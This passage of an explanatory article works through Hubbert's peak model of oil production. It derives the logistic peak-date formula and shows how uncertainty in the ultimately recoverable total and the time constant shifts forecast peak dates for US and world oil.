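# Forecasting a production peak with Hubbert's model: how the assumed total and the time constant limit what it can predict

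## What Hubbert's peak model says

Hubbert's peak model is a method for forecasting when production of a finite resource, such as a country's oil, will peak and begin to fall. On a graph of yearly production against time, the model is a curve that rises from zero to a single peak and then falls back to zero. The area under the curve is the total quantity that people will ever extract. A forecaster who has the record of production so far and assumes a value for the total can draw the rest of the curve and read off the year of the peak.

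The method comes from M. King Hubbert, an American geologist at the oil company Shell. Hubbert presented it in a paper to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio, Texas, in March 1956, with forecasts for coal, oil and natural gas. It became famous for its forecast of United States oil production, which had been growing for almost a century. Hubbert expected production to peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. The wider argument over "peak oil", the date when world production will start to decline, grew out of that paper.

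### Two premises and a sheet of graph paper

Hubbert (1956) begins *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* by noting that the coal, oil and gas in the ground took about 500 million years to form. The amount that forms over the next few thousand years will be too small to matter, so mining and pumping draw down a fixed stock.

US crude oil production grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, so they would have raised annual production from 100 million barrels in 1903 to about 100 billion barrels (100 Gb). Hubbert put all the oil the country would ever produce at 150 Gb, so growth at that rate could not continue. Such growth also makes it easy to miss how soon it must end. The United States took 80 years to produce the first half of the oil it had extracted by the end of 1955, but only 16 years to produce the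 second half.

Hubbert relied on two premises to predict what follows the growth. The first is that production of a finite resource starts at zero and must end at zero, after passing through one or several maxima. The second comes from calculus. Yearly production is the slope of cumulative production, so the area under the production curve between two dates is the quantity extracted between them. The area under the whole curve is the total ever extracted, which cannot exceed the amount in the ground at the start.

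These premises are hard to argue with, but they are too weak to give a date, because infinitely many curves start and end at zero and enclose a given area. Hubbert narrowed the choice by drawing the curve on a grid. On the graph for US oil, each rectangle was 25 years wide and 1 Gb a year high, so it represented 25 Gb. A total of 150 Gb allowed six rectangles under the curve. Production up to 1956 had filled a little more than two, which left almost four. Production was still rising, so the peak had to come later, but not much later, because old fields give up their oil slowly and the long decline would take up a good part of the remaining area. Hubbert found it almost impossible to meet these conditions with a curve much different from the one in the paper.

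The squares constrain the curve's shape less when nearly all of the resource is still in the ground. On the graph for world coal, each square stood for 200 billion tons. The curve could cover 13 squares, and eight centuries of mining had filled less than half of one. So Hubbert also had to assume the height of the peak. He set it at about three times the production rate at the time, which put the peak at about the year 2150. A higher peak would come sooner.

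Hubbert's 1956 paper contains no logistic equation, though many people suppose that its curve for US oil was a logistic bell, the symmetric shape that now carries his name. In a 1982 chapter of the National Bureau of Standards' *Oil and Gas Supply Modeling*, Hubbert wrote that the curves were "not based upon any empirical equations" and that only the area and the need for a gradual decline had constrained them. Jean Laherrère, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve*, pointed out that the curve's top is fatter than that of a logistic bell and that Hubbert probably drew it by hand. In the same journal's *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, a correspondent added that the curve is not symmetric about its 1970 peak. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, by Jones and Willms, mistakenly credits the 1956 paper with a logistic formula in three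 parameters. According to Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for Global Oil Depletion*, Hubbert was referring to the logistic by 1959 but derived it formally only in 1982.

### Totals, rates and reserves

Every forecast of this kind uses the same few quantities. The figures Hubbert used for the United States as of 1 January 1956 illustrate them.

| Quantity | Meaning | United States, 1 January 1956 |
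|---|---|---|
| Ultimately recoverable resource (K) | Everything that people will ever extract, past and future | 150 Gb (assumed) |
| Cumulative production (Q) | Everything extracted so far | 52.5 Gb |
| Production rate (P) | The quantity extracted per year | 2.42 Gb a year (during 1955) |
| Remaining recoverable resource (K − Q) | Everything still to come | 97.5 Gb |
| Proved reserves | Oil in known fields that companies can recover with near certainty at current prices and with current technology | 30.0 Gb |

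Q and P come from records. K is a judgement about the future, and nearly all the uncertainty in a forecast sits there.

Newcomers most often confuse reserves with resources. Reserves are the oil that companies have found and expect to extract at a profit. Sorrell and Speirs give the usual grades by estimated probability of profitable extraction: 90 percent for "proved" reserves, 50 percent for "proved and probable" reserves, and 10 percent for the total that also includes "possible" reserves. Resources also include oil that nobody has found yet and oil in known fields that nobody can yet extract at a profit. In the American example, proved reserves made up less than a third of the 97.5 Gb still to be produced. The other 67.5 Gb had to come from new discoveries and from reserve growth, the upward revision over time of how much oil known fields will yield.

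K counts only the oil that can be recovered, not all the oil in the ground. Hubbert (1959), in *Techniques of Prediction with Applications to Petroleum Industry*, estimated that US reservoirs outside Alaska had originally held 350 to 500 Gb of oil, most of which the wells of the time would have left in the ground. Better recovery methods can therefore raise K without new discoveries.

An older rule of thumb, which does not use K, divides reserves by yearly production to estimate the number of years left. For the United States in 1956, this reserves-to-production ratio was 30.0 / 2.42, or about 12 years. Taken literally, that meant the country's wells would be empty by 1968, but production peaked in 1970.

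World figures also count against the rule. Using data from the oil company BP, Jones and Willms found in *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* that the world ratio of reserves to yearly production rose by about half a year per year from 1980 to 2016, even though production grew by more than 50 percent. The supposed date of exhaustion therefore moved later by more than a year each year. In 2014 the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in Britain used this reasoning to estimate that the world's oil would last 40 years. The 2016 figures, 1,706.7 Gb of reserves and 35.24 Gb of yearly production, give 48 years.

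The reserves-to-production ratio has two problems. First, reserves are a working stock that companies refill through discovery and reserve growth. World reserves rose by about 29 Gb a year over those decades, even after subtracting the oil produced. Second, dividing by this year's production means assuming that production will stay level until the oil runs out, but oil regions decline long before then. Replacing reserves with the full recoverable total does not fix the second problem, as Hubbert's coal figures show. The world's coal would have lasted about 1,250 years from 1956 at a constant rate of mining, but with mining still growing, production would peak in only about 200 years.

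### The logistic equation

The version of the model that most forecasters now use replaces the hand-drawn curve with an equation:

P = rQ(1 − Q/K)

The factor Q makes production grow with the amount already extracted. A barrel burned in 1920 does not itself help anyone pump another in 1950, but Jones and Willms suggest treating Q as a rough measure of the size of the oil economy, whose equipment, pipelines and customers all raise production.

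While cumulative production Q is tiny compared with the assumed total K, the factor (1 − Q/K) is almost 1, so the equation reduces to P = rQ and Q grows exponentially at a rate r per year. The time constant τ = 1/r, measured in years, sets the width of the production curve.

The 1 − Q/K term is the share of the recoverable total still in the ground, and it slows the growth of Q as extraction proceeds. When a tenth of the total has been extracted, the term equals 0.9 and has little effect. At the halfway point it cuts the proportional growth rate of Q to half of r, and near the end it reduces production almost to zero.

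The 1956 figures are enough to calculate r and the time constant. Production in 1955 was 2.42 Gb, or 4.6 percent of the 52.5 Gb extracted by the end of that year. With K at 150 Gb, the factor that slows growth was 1 − 52.5/150 = 0.65. Dividing 4.6 percent by 0.65 gives an r of about 7.1 percent a year, and so a time constant of about 14 years.

Hubbert's derivation in the National Bureau of Standards chapter sets time aside and treats P as a function of Q, because Q has definite limits, 0 and K, whereas a production curve plotted against time trails off at both ends. P has to be zero at each limit. One can write a smooth curve of this kind as a power series:

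P = c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …

Since P is zero when Q is zero, c₀ must be zero. With c₁Q alone, P would keep rising in a straight line. Adding c₂Q² is enough to bring P back to zero, and for that to happen at Q = K, c₂ must equal −c₁/K. With r in place of c₁, the result is the logistic equation, P = rQ(1 − Q/K).

The logistic is the simplest formula that satisfies the boundary conditions, and these steps don't depend on anything specific to oil. Hubbert presented it only as a simple idealization of real data, just as the Gaussian error curve idealizes real measurement errors.

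The simplicity does have strong consequences. Plotted against Q, the equation is a parabola with a single top midway between its zeros, so production peaks when exactly half of K is out of the ground. Putting Q = K/2 into the equation gives the height of the peak:

P = r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4

For the American figures, peak production is about 2.66 Gb a year, very near the peak of roughly 2.7 Gb in Hubbert's freehand curve. The model's curve is also symmetric about its peak, because P depends on the product of Q and K − Q, which is the same when a fifth of the total has been extracted as when a fifth is left.

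Solving the equation for time gives the S-shaped logistic curve that the Belgian demographer Pierre-François Verhulst had worked out for human populations in the 1830s and 1840s:

Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t_m)/τ))

Here t_m is the year of the peak. Three numbers, K, τ and t_m, determine the whole history of the resource. Going from 10 percent extracted to 90 percent, for instance, always takes about 4.4 time constants, or some 62 years when τ is 14 years.

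Hubbert wrote in 1982 that there was "no necessity" for a production curve to have a single maximum or to be symmetric, and that the smaller the region, the more irregular its curve was likely to be. His usual example was Illinois. Drillers there found the fields that surface geology could reveal, and production peaked around 1908 to 1910, then declined for a quarter of a century. The seismograph then let geologists map the rocks beneath the glacial debris that covers the state, and by 1940 production had climbed to about four times the first peak. In 1956, Hubbert concluded from counting squares that a third cycle was still to come. A third, lower peak followed when companies flooded the old fields with water to push out more oil.

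Hubbert expected one main peak in a country as large as the United States because production from thousands of fields overlaps and their irregularities tend to cancel. But he held that only from the data could one tell whether the curve's decline would mirror its rise.

### Predicting a date or estimating the total

Forecasters either take K from another source and use the model to calculate the date of the peak, or estimate K by fitting the curve to past production.

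In 1956 Hubbert took the American total from existing estimates. Published figures, and the geologists and managers he asked at Shell, put it at 150 to 200 Gb, and he worked out the peak dates this range implied. Within about five years of his forecast, new estimates had reached 250, 300, 400 and finally 590 Gb. Hubbert considered the new information behind them insignificant, and he thought the industry had realized that only a much larger total could push back the predicted peak. A total of 590 Gb would have moved it almost to 2000. The model is not much help in dating a peak when experts' estimates of the total differ fourfold.

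In a 1962 report for the National Academy of Sciences, Hubbert derived K from the data instead of starting from an estimate of it. He fitted logistic curves to the records of discovery and production, with production trailing discovery by about ten and a half years, and got a K of 170 Gb.

This second use depends far more on the logistic shape. If K is estimated independently, it fixes the area under the curve, which largely determines the forecast, so even a hill drawn freehand is good enough. But when K comes from the fit, the only evidence of its size is how far production has fallen below exponential growth. If a recession or a government quota caused the slowdown, the forecaster will mistake it for depletion and set K too low. The evidence also comes late. Sorrell and Speirs note that production data can yield an estimate of K only after the yearly increase in production has passed its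 maximum, and that the estimate is more reliable once production itself has peaked, when a forecast of the peak date is no longer needed.

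## Calculating a peak date from the total and the time constant

Once a forecaster has chosen a value for K, the logistic model also needs the amount of the resource already extracted and a time constant to give a peak date. The one-line calculation also shows which input affects the date most, and this changes considerably as a region ages.

### Two formulas for the date

Start from the logistic curve in the form that contains the peak date:

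Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t_m)/τ))

Let Q0 be cumulative production at some date t0, usually the latest date with good records. Putting t0 and Q0 into the curve and rearranging gives

K/Q0 = 1 + e^((t_m − t0)/τ)

Subtract 1 from both sides, take the natural logarithm (ln), and multiply by τ:

t_m = t0 + τ ln(K/Q0 − 1)

The quantity inside the logarithm is the remaining resource divided by the resource already extracted. If nine barrels remain for every barrel extracted, the logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so the peak lies 2.2 time constants ahead. If the two amounts are equal, the logarithm is zero and production is at its peak now. If less remains than has been extracted, the logarithm is negative and the formula gives a peak in the past.

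Statistical yearbooks do not list τ, but they do list production. According to the logistic equation, today's production P0 equals (Q0/τ)(1 − Q0/K), and solving for τ gives

τ = (Q0/P0)(1 − Q0/K)

With this in place of τ, the waiting time until the peak is

t_m − t0 = (Q0/P0)(1 − Q0/K) ln(K/Q0 − 1)

The ratio Q0/P0 is the number of years it would take to repeat all past production at today's rate. Every term on the right-hand side except K now comes from records.

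The same result appears in the literature in several notations. Jones and Willms, in *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*, write b for the logarithm, so their peak comes b/r years after the starting date. Claerbout and Muir (2008), in *Hubbert math*, show that the common forms of Hubbert's equation are equivalent, but they use τ for the peak year and ω for the growth rate. Alfred Cavallo, in *Hubbert’s model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), writes a for K/Q0 − 1 and reports that Hubbert's 1962 fit to American production had a K of 170 Gb and an a of 46.8, with time counted from the middle of 1910. The article prints the growth rate as 0.687 a year, but that would have put the peak in 1916, so the rate must be 0.0687. The logarithm of 46.8 is 3.85, and dividing it by 0.0687 gives 56 years, which puts the peak in 1966.

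### The American forecast of 1956

Hubbert built the 150 Gb total for the United States from other people's estimates. Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had estimated 110 Gb for the country's land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 Gb because recovery practices had improved. He then added 20 Gb for the waters off Texas, Louisiana and California, rounding up from government estimates of 15 to 17 Gb. As a check, he took another geologist's figure of 170 Gb for all liquid hydrocarbons and scaled it by crude oil's share of proved reserves, which gave 144 Gb. Hubbert reached the alternative total of 200 Gb without such estimates, by supposing that the first figure was 50 Gb too low. That error would equal eight fields the size of East Texas, a giant field at the time.

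In the 1956 figures, Q0/P0 was 21.7 years, and a K of 150 Gb gives the same time constant as before, 14.1 years. The remaining 97.5 Gb was 1.86 times the amount already produced, and the natural logarithm of 1.86 is 0.62. Multiplying 14.1 by 0.62 gives 8.7 years, so the peak falls in late 1964, or about 1965.

The table repeats the calculation for larger totals, up to the rival estimate of 590 Gb.

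| Assumed K (Gb) | Share extracted by 1956 | τ (years) | ln(K/Q0 − 1) | Years to the peak | Peak date | Peak rate (Gb a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 35% | 14.1 | 0.62 | 8.7 | about 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 26% | 16.0 | 1.03 | 16.5 | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 350 | 15% | 18.4 | 1.73 | 32.0 | 1988 | 4.7 |
| 590 | 9% | 19.8 | 2.33 | 46.0 | about 2002 | 7.5 |

The inputs are slightly mismatched because P0 is an average over 1955 and Q0 is a total at the end of that year. Centering both on the middle of 1955 moves the first date by only five weeks.

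Hubbert's hand-drawn curves peaked at about 1965 for 150 Gb and about 1970 for 200 Gb. The formula reproduces the first date but gives a date two years later for 200 Gb, because a logistic curve can't peak until half of K has been produced. To reach 100 Gb by the start of 1970, American producers would have had to average 3.4 Gb a year for 14 years, 40 percent more than they produced in 1955. A freehand curve can peak before that point and make up the missing area with a slower decline. The formula gives 1970 for a K of 200 Gb if τ stays at 14.1 years, but then the curve puts current production at 2.75 Gb a year, about 13 percent too high.

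For a total of 350 Gb, Cavallo's article in Oil & Gas Journal gives a peak in 1982, six years earlier than the table, mostly because its time constant is shorter. Cavallo fitted the curve to production from 1911 to 1961 instead of relying on one year's figure, and the resulting peak rate of 15 million barrels a day corresponds to a τ of about 16 years.

### How errors in K and τ move the date

Calculus gives the effect of a small error in either input. If τ stays fixed, each extra unit of K delays the peak by

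τ / (K − Q0) years

For the United States in 1956, with K at 150 Gb, that is 14.1/97.5, or 0.145 years, so each extra billion barrels delays the peak by 53 days. The delay shrinks as K grows, because each extra billion barrels is a smaller share of the oil that remains. At 590 Gb it is 13 days.

If K stays fixed, each extra year of τ delays the peak by

ln(K/Q0 − 1) years

The error in the peak date is the error in τ multiplied by the same logarithm as before, which is the number of time constants between now and the peak. When 1 percent of the resource is gone, the peak is 4.6 time constants away, so an error of one year in τ shifts the date by 4.6 years. When 27 percent is gone, the same error shifts the date by one year, and at the peak it has no effect.

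The next table shows the consequences for a region with a τ of 20 years. Each of the last three columns changes only one input.

| Share of K extracted | Years to the peak | Delay if τ is 10% longer | Delay if K is 10% larger | Delay if K doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 9.2 years | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 44 | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 15 years |
| 25% | 22 | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 17 years |
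| 35% | 12 | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 0 | none | 3.6 years | 22 years |

Until between a fifth and a quarter of the total has been produced, a given percentage error in the time constant τ shifts the calculated peak date more than the same percentage error in the total K. Most arguments about peak dates have been about K, which makes sense for a mature region.

The last column shows that doubling the resource falls far short of doubling the time until the peak. When K is much larger than Q0, the −1 inside the logarithm has little effect, so doubling K adds about 0.7, the logarithm of 2, and delays the peak by only about 0.7τ. Production growing exponentially at a rate of 1/τ doubles every 0.7τ years, and each doubling period uses up about as much of the resource as all the time before it. A second resource as large as the first therefore adds only about one doubling period.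 The delay is longer when depletion is well advanced, because growth has slowed by then. When half of the original K has been produced, doubling K delays the peak by 1.1τ.

If a forecaster calculates τ from current production, τ also depends on K, so the two are not the separate inputs assumed so far. Raising the American total from 150 to 200 Gb delayed the peak by 7.8 years. The larger remainder accounts for 5.8 of those years, and the rise in τ from 14.1 to 16.0 years accounts for the other two. The formula τ/(K − Q0) therefore understates the full effect of a larger K. However large K is, though, τ can't exceed Q0/P0, which was 21.7 years in the American case.

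### Three ways to set the time constant

The logistic curve has three parameters. Choosing K fixes one, and making the curve pass through today's cumulative production fixes another. To fix the third, the forecaster needs one more fact, and three are commonly used.

One way to estimate the time constant is to divide one by the growth rate in the early decades, when depletion was still negligible. This method draws on a long record, so a single odd year has little effect on it. But in the logistic model, production grows at r(1 − 2Q/K) a year, so growth has fallen a fifth below r by the time a tenth of K is gone. A forecaster who measures growth too late will therefore set τ too high. The opposite error is to assume that an industry's early growth would have continued but for depletion. For example, US oil production fell below its 7.9 percent growth trend in about 1930, at the start of the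 Great Depression.

Another way to set τ is to calculate it from current production, P0, as in the American calculation above. The resulting curve matches both annual and cumulative production on the starting date, but the forecast then depends on a single year's output. If a recession makes P0 10 percent low, τ and the waiting time both come out 11 percent too long. Quotas have the same effect. According to Cavallo's article, when Hubbert published the 1962 forecast, the United States was producing 7.1 million barrels a day while another 3.6 million barrels a day of capacity stood idle, largely because state regulators limited output to market demand. At full capacity, P0 would have been about 50 percent higher and τ about a third shorter.

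The last way to get τ is to assume a peak rate. Production in the logistic model peaks at K/(4τ), so τ = K/(4 × peak rate). This is the weakest of the three methods because the forecaster must guess the peak rate to calculate the peak date.

For his 1956 forecast of world oil production, Hubbert again took the total from Weeks, who had estimated 610 Gb on land and 400 Gb under the continental shelves, roughly 1,000 Gb in all. New discoveries had shown that the estimate for the Middle East was much too low, so Hubbert raised it from 155 to 375 Gb, calling the new figure a rough order of magnitude. With the increase for the United States, the world total came to about 1,250 Gb. Hubbert then guessed that production would peak at two and a half times its 1956 rate, and drew a curve that peaked in about 2000.

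Jones and Willms take the peak rate to be 12.5 Gb a year, which implies production of 5 Gb a year in 1956. That peak requires an r of 4 percent a year and a τ of 25 years on a logistic curve with a K of 1,250 Gb. But Hubbert's paper gives 7 percent a year for the growth phase of world oil production. The table compares the three methods for both forecasts. For the world, Q0 is about 88 Gb, based on Hubbert's statement that about 7 percent of the world's oil and gas was gone. The American peak rate of 2.7 Gb a year comes from Hubbert's freehand curve.

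| Fact used to set τ | US, K = 150 Gb: τ | US peak | World, K = 1,250 Gb: τ | World peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth (7.9% and 7% a year) | 12.7 years | 1964 | 14.3 years | 1993 |
| Current production (2.42 and 5 Gb a year) | 14.1 years | 1965 | 16.3 years | 1998 |
| Assumed peak rate (2.7 and 12.5 Gb a year) | 13.9 years | 1965 | 25 years | 2021 |

The American dates agree to within about a year, but the world dates span 28 years, although K is the same in every row. This is partly because the three values of τ disagree more for the world. A given difference in τ also moves the world date further, because the world peak was 2.6 time constants away and the American peak only 0.62. The American dates also spread out if K is large. At 590 Gb, early growth gives 1985 and current production gives 2002.

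If production followed a logistic curve, all three methods would give the same τ. When they differ, at least one input is wrong or production doesn't follow the curve. Here the assumed peak rate is probably wrong. Production of 5 billion barrels a year, growing at 7 percent, would pass 12.5 billion in 13 years, so Hubbert was assuming that growth would soon slow sharply with most of the oil still in the ground. World production passed that level in 1966.

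The freehand curve for the world can't have been logistic either. Even if production had jumped to 12.5 Gb a year in 1956 and stayed there, extracting half of K would have taken until 1999. With a straight-line climb from 5 to 12.5 Gb a year, only 38 percent of K would have been extracted by 2000. So Hubbert drew the peak well before the midpoint, with a long decline after it. With the same peak rate and total, the logistic formula puts the peak about twenty years later.

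### A few days for each billion barrels

By the 2000s, published estimates of the world total differed by a factor of two, and several researchers calculated how much this changed the predicted peak date. Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources*, fixed K at six values from 2,000 to 4,500 Gb. For each value, they found the logistic curve that best matched the history of world production, counting natural gas liquids, heavy oil and oil sands as well as ordinary crude. Bartlett (2000), in *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, had made a similar calculation using data up to 1995 and a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The Gaussian gave results very close to those from a logistic curve.

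| Assumed world K (Gb) | Peak, Sorrell and Speirs | Peak, Bartlett |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2001 | 2004 |
| 2,500 | 2009 | |
| 3,000 | 2016 | 2019 |
| 3,500 | 2023 | |
| 4,000 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 4,500 | 2034 (2032 in the text) | |

The dates for Sorrell and Speirs come from the labels on their graph. The last one disagrees with their text, where they write that a 125 percent increase in K delays the peak by only 23 years. That increase takes K from 2,000 to 4,500 Gb, which delays the peak by 33 years on the graph. The 23-year delay is for an increase from 2,500 to 4,500 Gb, or 80 percent.

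This slip does not change the main result. Sorrell and Speirs calculate that each extra billion barrels delays the peak by 4.7 days, so a one-year delay requires about 78 Gb. That is two and a half times what the world produced in 2007 and almost seven times what it discovered that year. Finding another British North Sea would delay the peak by six months. Bartlett's figure is 5.5 days per billion barrels, which matches the change in peak date when the assumed total rises from 2,000 to 3,000 Gb. Over the whole range from 2,000 to 4,000 Gb, Bartlett's peak moves by 26 years, or 4.7 days per billion barrels, the same as Sorrell and Speirs's figure.

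The short formula gives similar answers without curve fitting. Cumulative production was 1,128 Gb at the end of 2007, and yearly production was about 31 Gb. With these figures, the peak falls in 2012 for a K of 2,500 Gb and in 2038 for 4,500 Gb. Both dates are a little later than those in the table, because a curve fitted to the whole history need not match the latest year exactly. Bartlett's 26-year delay is also longer than the 0.7τ rule predicts. One reason is that the rule applies when little of the resource is gone, and nearly half of the 2,000 Gb was gone by 1995. Another is that the fitted curve became wider as K increased.

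The estimates of the world total that Sorrell and Speirs reviewed ran from 2,000 to 4,300 Gb. At 4.7 days per billion barrels, the choice of K within that range can move the calculated peak by up to 30 years. The shift per billion barrels is small because a billion barrels is only 0.05% of 2,000 Gb. Bartlett's corresponding figure for the United States is 39 days, mainly because a billion barrels is a much larger share of the American total.

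These exercises keep the curve symmetric. Kaufmann and Shiers (2008), in *Alternatives to conventional crude oil*, let the rates of growth and decline differ. They combined four values of K with four rates of growth before the peak and four rates of decline after it, to make 64 scenarios. Sorrell and Speirs report that 53 of the 64 peaked between 2009 and 2031. With the two rates held constant, raising K from 2,000 to 4,500 Gb delayed the peak by 20 to 25 years. The peak came after 2030 only if K was about 4,000 Gb or more and the decline afterwards was steep, starting at around 8 percent a year.

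The 64 scenarios are points on a grid, and nobody weighted them by likelihood, so 53 out of 64 does not mean an 83 percent chance. Kaufmann and Shiers describe the 22-year window as considerable uncertainty. The slowest growth they considered was 2 percent a year, but Sorrell and Speirs point out that the world's oil supply shrank in 2008.

### Can a forecast with a good total be wrong by decades?

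Adam Brandt, who had compared the production histories of 74 oil regions, wrote in 2007 that forecasts like Hubbert's "cannot be wrong by decades, regardless of the details" if they rest on good estimates of the total, K (quoted by Sorrell and Speirs). If he is right, forecasters could stop worrying about the shape of the curve and concentrate on estimating the total.

Each additional 78 Gb in K delays the calculated peak of world oil production by one year. Predicting the date to within ten years either way therefore requires knowing K to within about 780 Gb, or about a quarter of a 3,000 Gb total. This accuracy is possible, but the published estimates as a group did not achieve it.

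The rest of the claim is well supported as long as production keeps growing. Hallock, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting the limits to the availability and diversity of global conventional oil*, describe a model they had first run a decade earlier, which simulated 46 countries separately and added up the results. They varied K from 1,900 to 3,900 Gb, used a low and a high path for demand growth, started the decline once 50 or 60 percent of the total had been produced, and capped each country's yearly growth at 5, 7.5 or 15 percent. Across the 36 scenarios, the start of the decline in world production ranged from 2004 to 2053. No input other than K moved that date by more than ten years. Each extra 100 Gb delayed the decline by less than two years, which is consistent with the simpler models.

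Both of their demand paths went up, however. Wood, Long and Morehouse of the US Energy Information Administration tested a wider range of growth in *Long-Term World Oil Supply Scenarios*. In their scenarios, production grows by a constant percentage until it peaks, then declines so that the remaining oil always equals ten years of production at the current rate. They combined three values of K from a US Geological Survey assessment with four growth rates. Al-Husseini (2006) lists the twelve resulting peak dates in *The debate over Hubbert’s Peak*.

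| Assumed world K (Gb) | 3% growth | 2% growth | 1% growth | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,248 | 2021 | 2026 | 2033 | 2045 |
| 3,003 | 2030 | 2037 | 2050 | 2075 |
| 3,896 | 2037 | 2047 | 2067 | 2112 |

With growth of 2 percent, adding almost 900 Gb to the middle estimate delays the peak by ten years, as Brandt's claim would lead one to expect. With no growth, the same addition delays it by 37 years, because production stays at about 24.6 Gb a year and each billion barrels lasts 15 days instead of the four or five it lasts when production is growing.

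The middle row is stronger evidence against the claim. Even if a forecaster knows that K is exactly 3,003 Gb, the peak can come in 2030 or in 2075, depending on growth. The 2075 date comes from a level line, which arguably isn't much of a peak, and Wood and colleagues did not think their most extreme dates likely. But even an ordinary change in growth, from 2 percent to 1 percent, delays the peak by 13 years, more than the extra 900 Gb does.

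The peak date also depends on the shape of the curve. For a total of about 3,000 Gb, Bartlett's symmetric curve peaks in 2019, and the scenario with 2 percent growth peaks in 2037. Wood and colleagues get the later date by assuming that production grows until at least three-quarters of the oil is gone and then falls by about 10 percent a year. They took the ten-year ratio from the United States, where it compares production with proved reserves alone, so it is poor evidence for how much of the ultimate total will remain at a world peak. This choice probably contributes to their late dates. Production in Brandt's regions usually declined more slowly than it had grown, so such a steep decline looks unlikely. But a good estimate of K can't rule it out without evidence of this kind.

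So Brandt's claim also requires production to keep growing at a fairly steady rate until depletion slows it. The logistic formula assumes this, because τ stands for a growth rate that only depletion can reduce. Hubbert's US forecast met this condition fairly well. According to Oil & Gas Journal, US demand for petroleum grew by 4.7 percent a year in the 1950s and by about 3.9 percent a year in the 1960s. Cavallo thought this growth was the most important factor in Hubbert's favor, because slower growth would have left more time for new technology, changes in market rules and political upheavals to invalidate the forecast.

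## Choosing the ultimately recoverable total

Brandt's claim takes a good estimate of K for granted. While a region's production is still climbing, forecasters have to get that estimate from evidence about rocks, fields and drilling. Sorrell and Speirs divide K into four parts:

K = cumulative production + reserves + future reserve growth + oil yet to find

Reserve growth and undiscovered oil are the hardest to estimate, and most disagreements about K are about them.

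### Four ways to estimate the oil in a region

| Method | Data it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rock volume and analogy | Maps, seismic surveys, and yields from similar basins | Little or no drilling so far |
| Expert judgement | Several geologists and whatever evidence they have | Any stage, including regions with unusual restrictions on exploration |
| Field-size distribution | An estimated size for every known field | Many discoveries in geologically uniform rock |
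| Discovery record | Total discoveries by year or by amount of drilling | Well-explored regions where companies could drill freely |

Where nobody has drilled, geologists can estimate the recoverable oil by multiplying the volume of sedimentary rock by the yield per cubic mile of a better-known basin with similar geology. Typical yields run from 0.01 million to 2 million barrels per cubic mile, so a basin with 10,000 cubic miles of sediment might yield 0.1 to 20 Gb. In 1965 geologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) used area instead of volume. They sorted the world's sedimentary areas into categories that matched American ones, multiplied each area by the factor for its category, and added up the results.

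Newer assessments cover smaller areas and multiply more factors: the volume of reservoir rock, the fraction of the rock that is pore space, the fraction of the pore space that holds oil, and the fraction of that oil that wells can recover. Since all of these are uncertain, a computer draws random values for them many times and calculates the spread of the results. The factors are rarely independent. If oil is easier to recover from more porous rock, treating porosity and the recoverable fraction as independent makes the spread too narrow.

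Expert assessments usually combine probability distributions from several geologists, sometimes after a group discussion. This method can account for circumstances that a formula would miss, but outsiders can't easily check it. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists organized a large assessment of this kind, with coordinators for each region. According to *Future Petroleum Provinces in US Summary* (1970), geologists covering the sparsely drilled areas wanted more information on which to base an opinion. *M. King Hubbert and His Contemporaries in Pre-1975 Oil and Gas Resource Appraisal* describes some earlier national totals as merely the results of polls of industry geologists.

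Hubbert's estimate of 150 Gb for the United States combined analogy with judgement. Weeks's figure for the land area came from a study of sedimentary basins and assumed the production methods of about 1948. Government geologists had estimated most of the offshore oil from the productivity of the neighboring land. Hubbert used his own judgement to raise the land figure, and the further 50 Gb in his alternative total of 200 Gb was not based on any particular rocks or fields. Within two years Weeks had raised his US estimate to 240 Gb, with perhaps as much again from secondary recovery, such as injecting water into old fields.

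Once companies have found many fields, their sizes provide better evidence. Most of a region's oil usually lies in a few large fields. One common assumption is a power law, in which the number of fields larger than a size V is

N(V) = A × V^(−α)

Here A sets the number of fields and α sets how quickly they become more common as size decreases. The forecaster fits the line to the larger fields, where the record is nearly complete, and extends it to smaller ones. The value of α strongly affects how much of the oil is in small fields. Suppose fields range from 1 million to 1,000 million barrels. If α is 0.5, fields above 100 million barrels hold 71 percent of the oil and those below 10 million hold 7 percent. If α is 1, each group holds a third.

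Geologists disagree about whether field sizes follow a power law. Early studies found a lognormal distribution, in which medium-sized fields are the most common. But companies often leave small discoveries undeveloped and out of the statistics, so the shortage of small fields in the data may be partly an artifact. Attanasi and Charpentier, whom Sorrell and Speirs cite, found that switching from a power law to a lognormal distribution cut oil estimates by 16 percent, mostly because it allowed for fewer large fields.

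Estimating K from the discovery record requires less detailed data. Cumulative discoveries, meaning past production plus reserves, rise steeply while companies are finding the big fields, then level off toward a total that is an estimate of K. Discoveries level off years before production does, so this estimate is available earlier than one from the production curve. Plotting discoveries against wells or feet drilled, instead of years, removes some of the effect of recessions. But the curve can start climbing again if a government opens a new area or a new technique reaches different rocks.

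These methods can give very different estimates for the same basin. Sorrell and Speirs describe Ahlbrandt and Klett's comparison of seven methods. For the well-explored Sirte Basin in Libya, the estimates of undiscovered oil and gas ranged from 10 to 48 billion barrels of oil equivalent. The highest came from a power law and exceeded everything found there so far. In Argentina's Neuquén Basin, a method that assumed fewer small fields gave an estimate of undiscovered oil and gas smaller than the discoveries of the previous five years.

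### The 590 billion barrels

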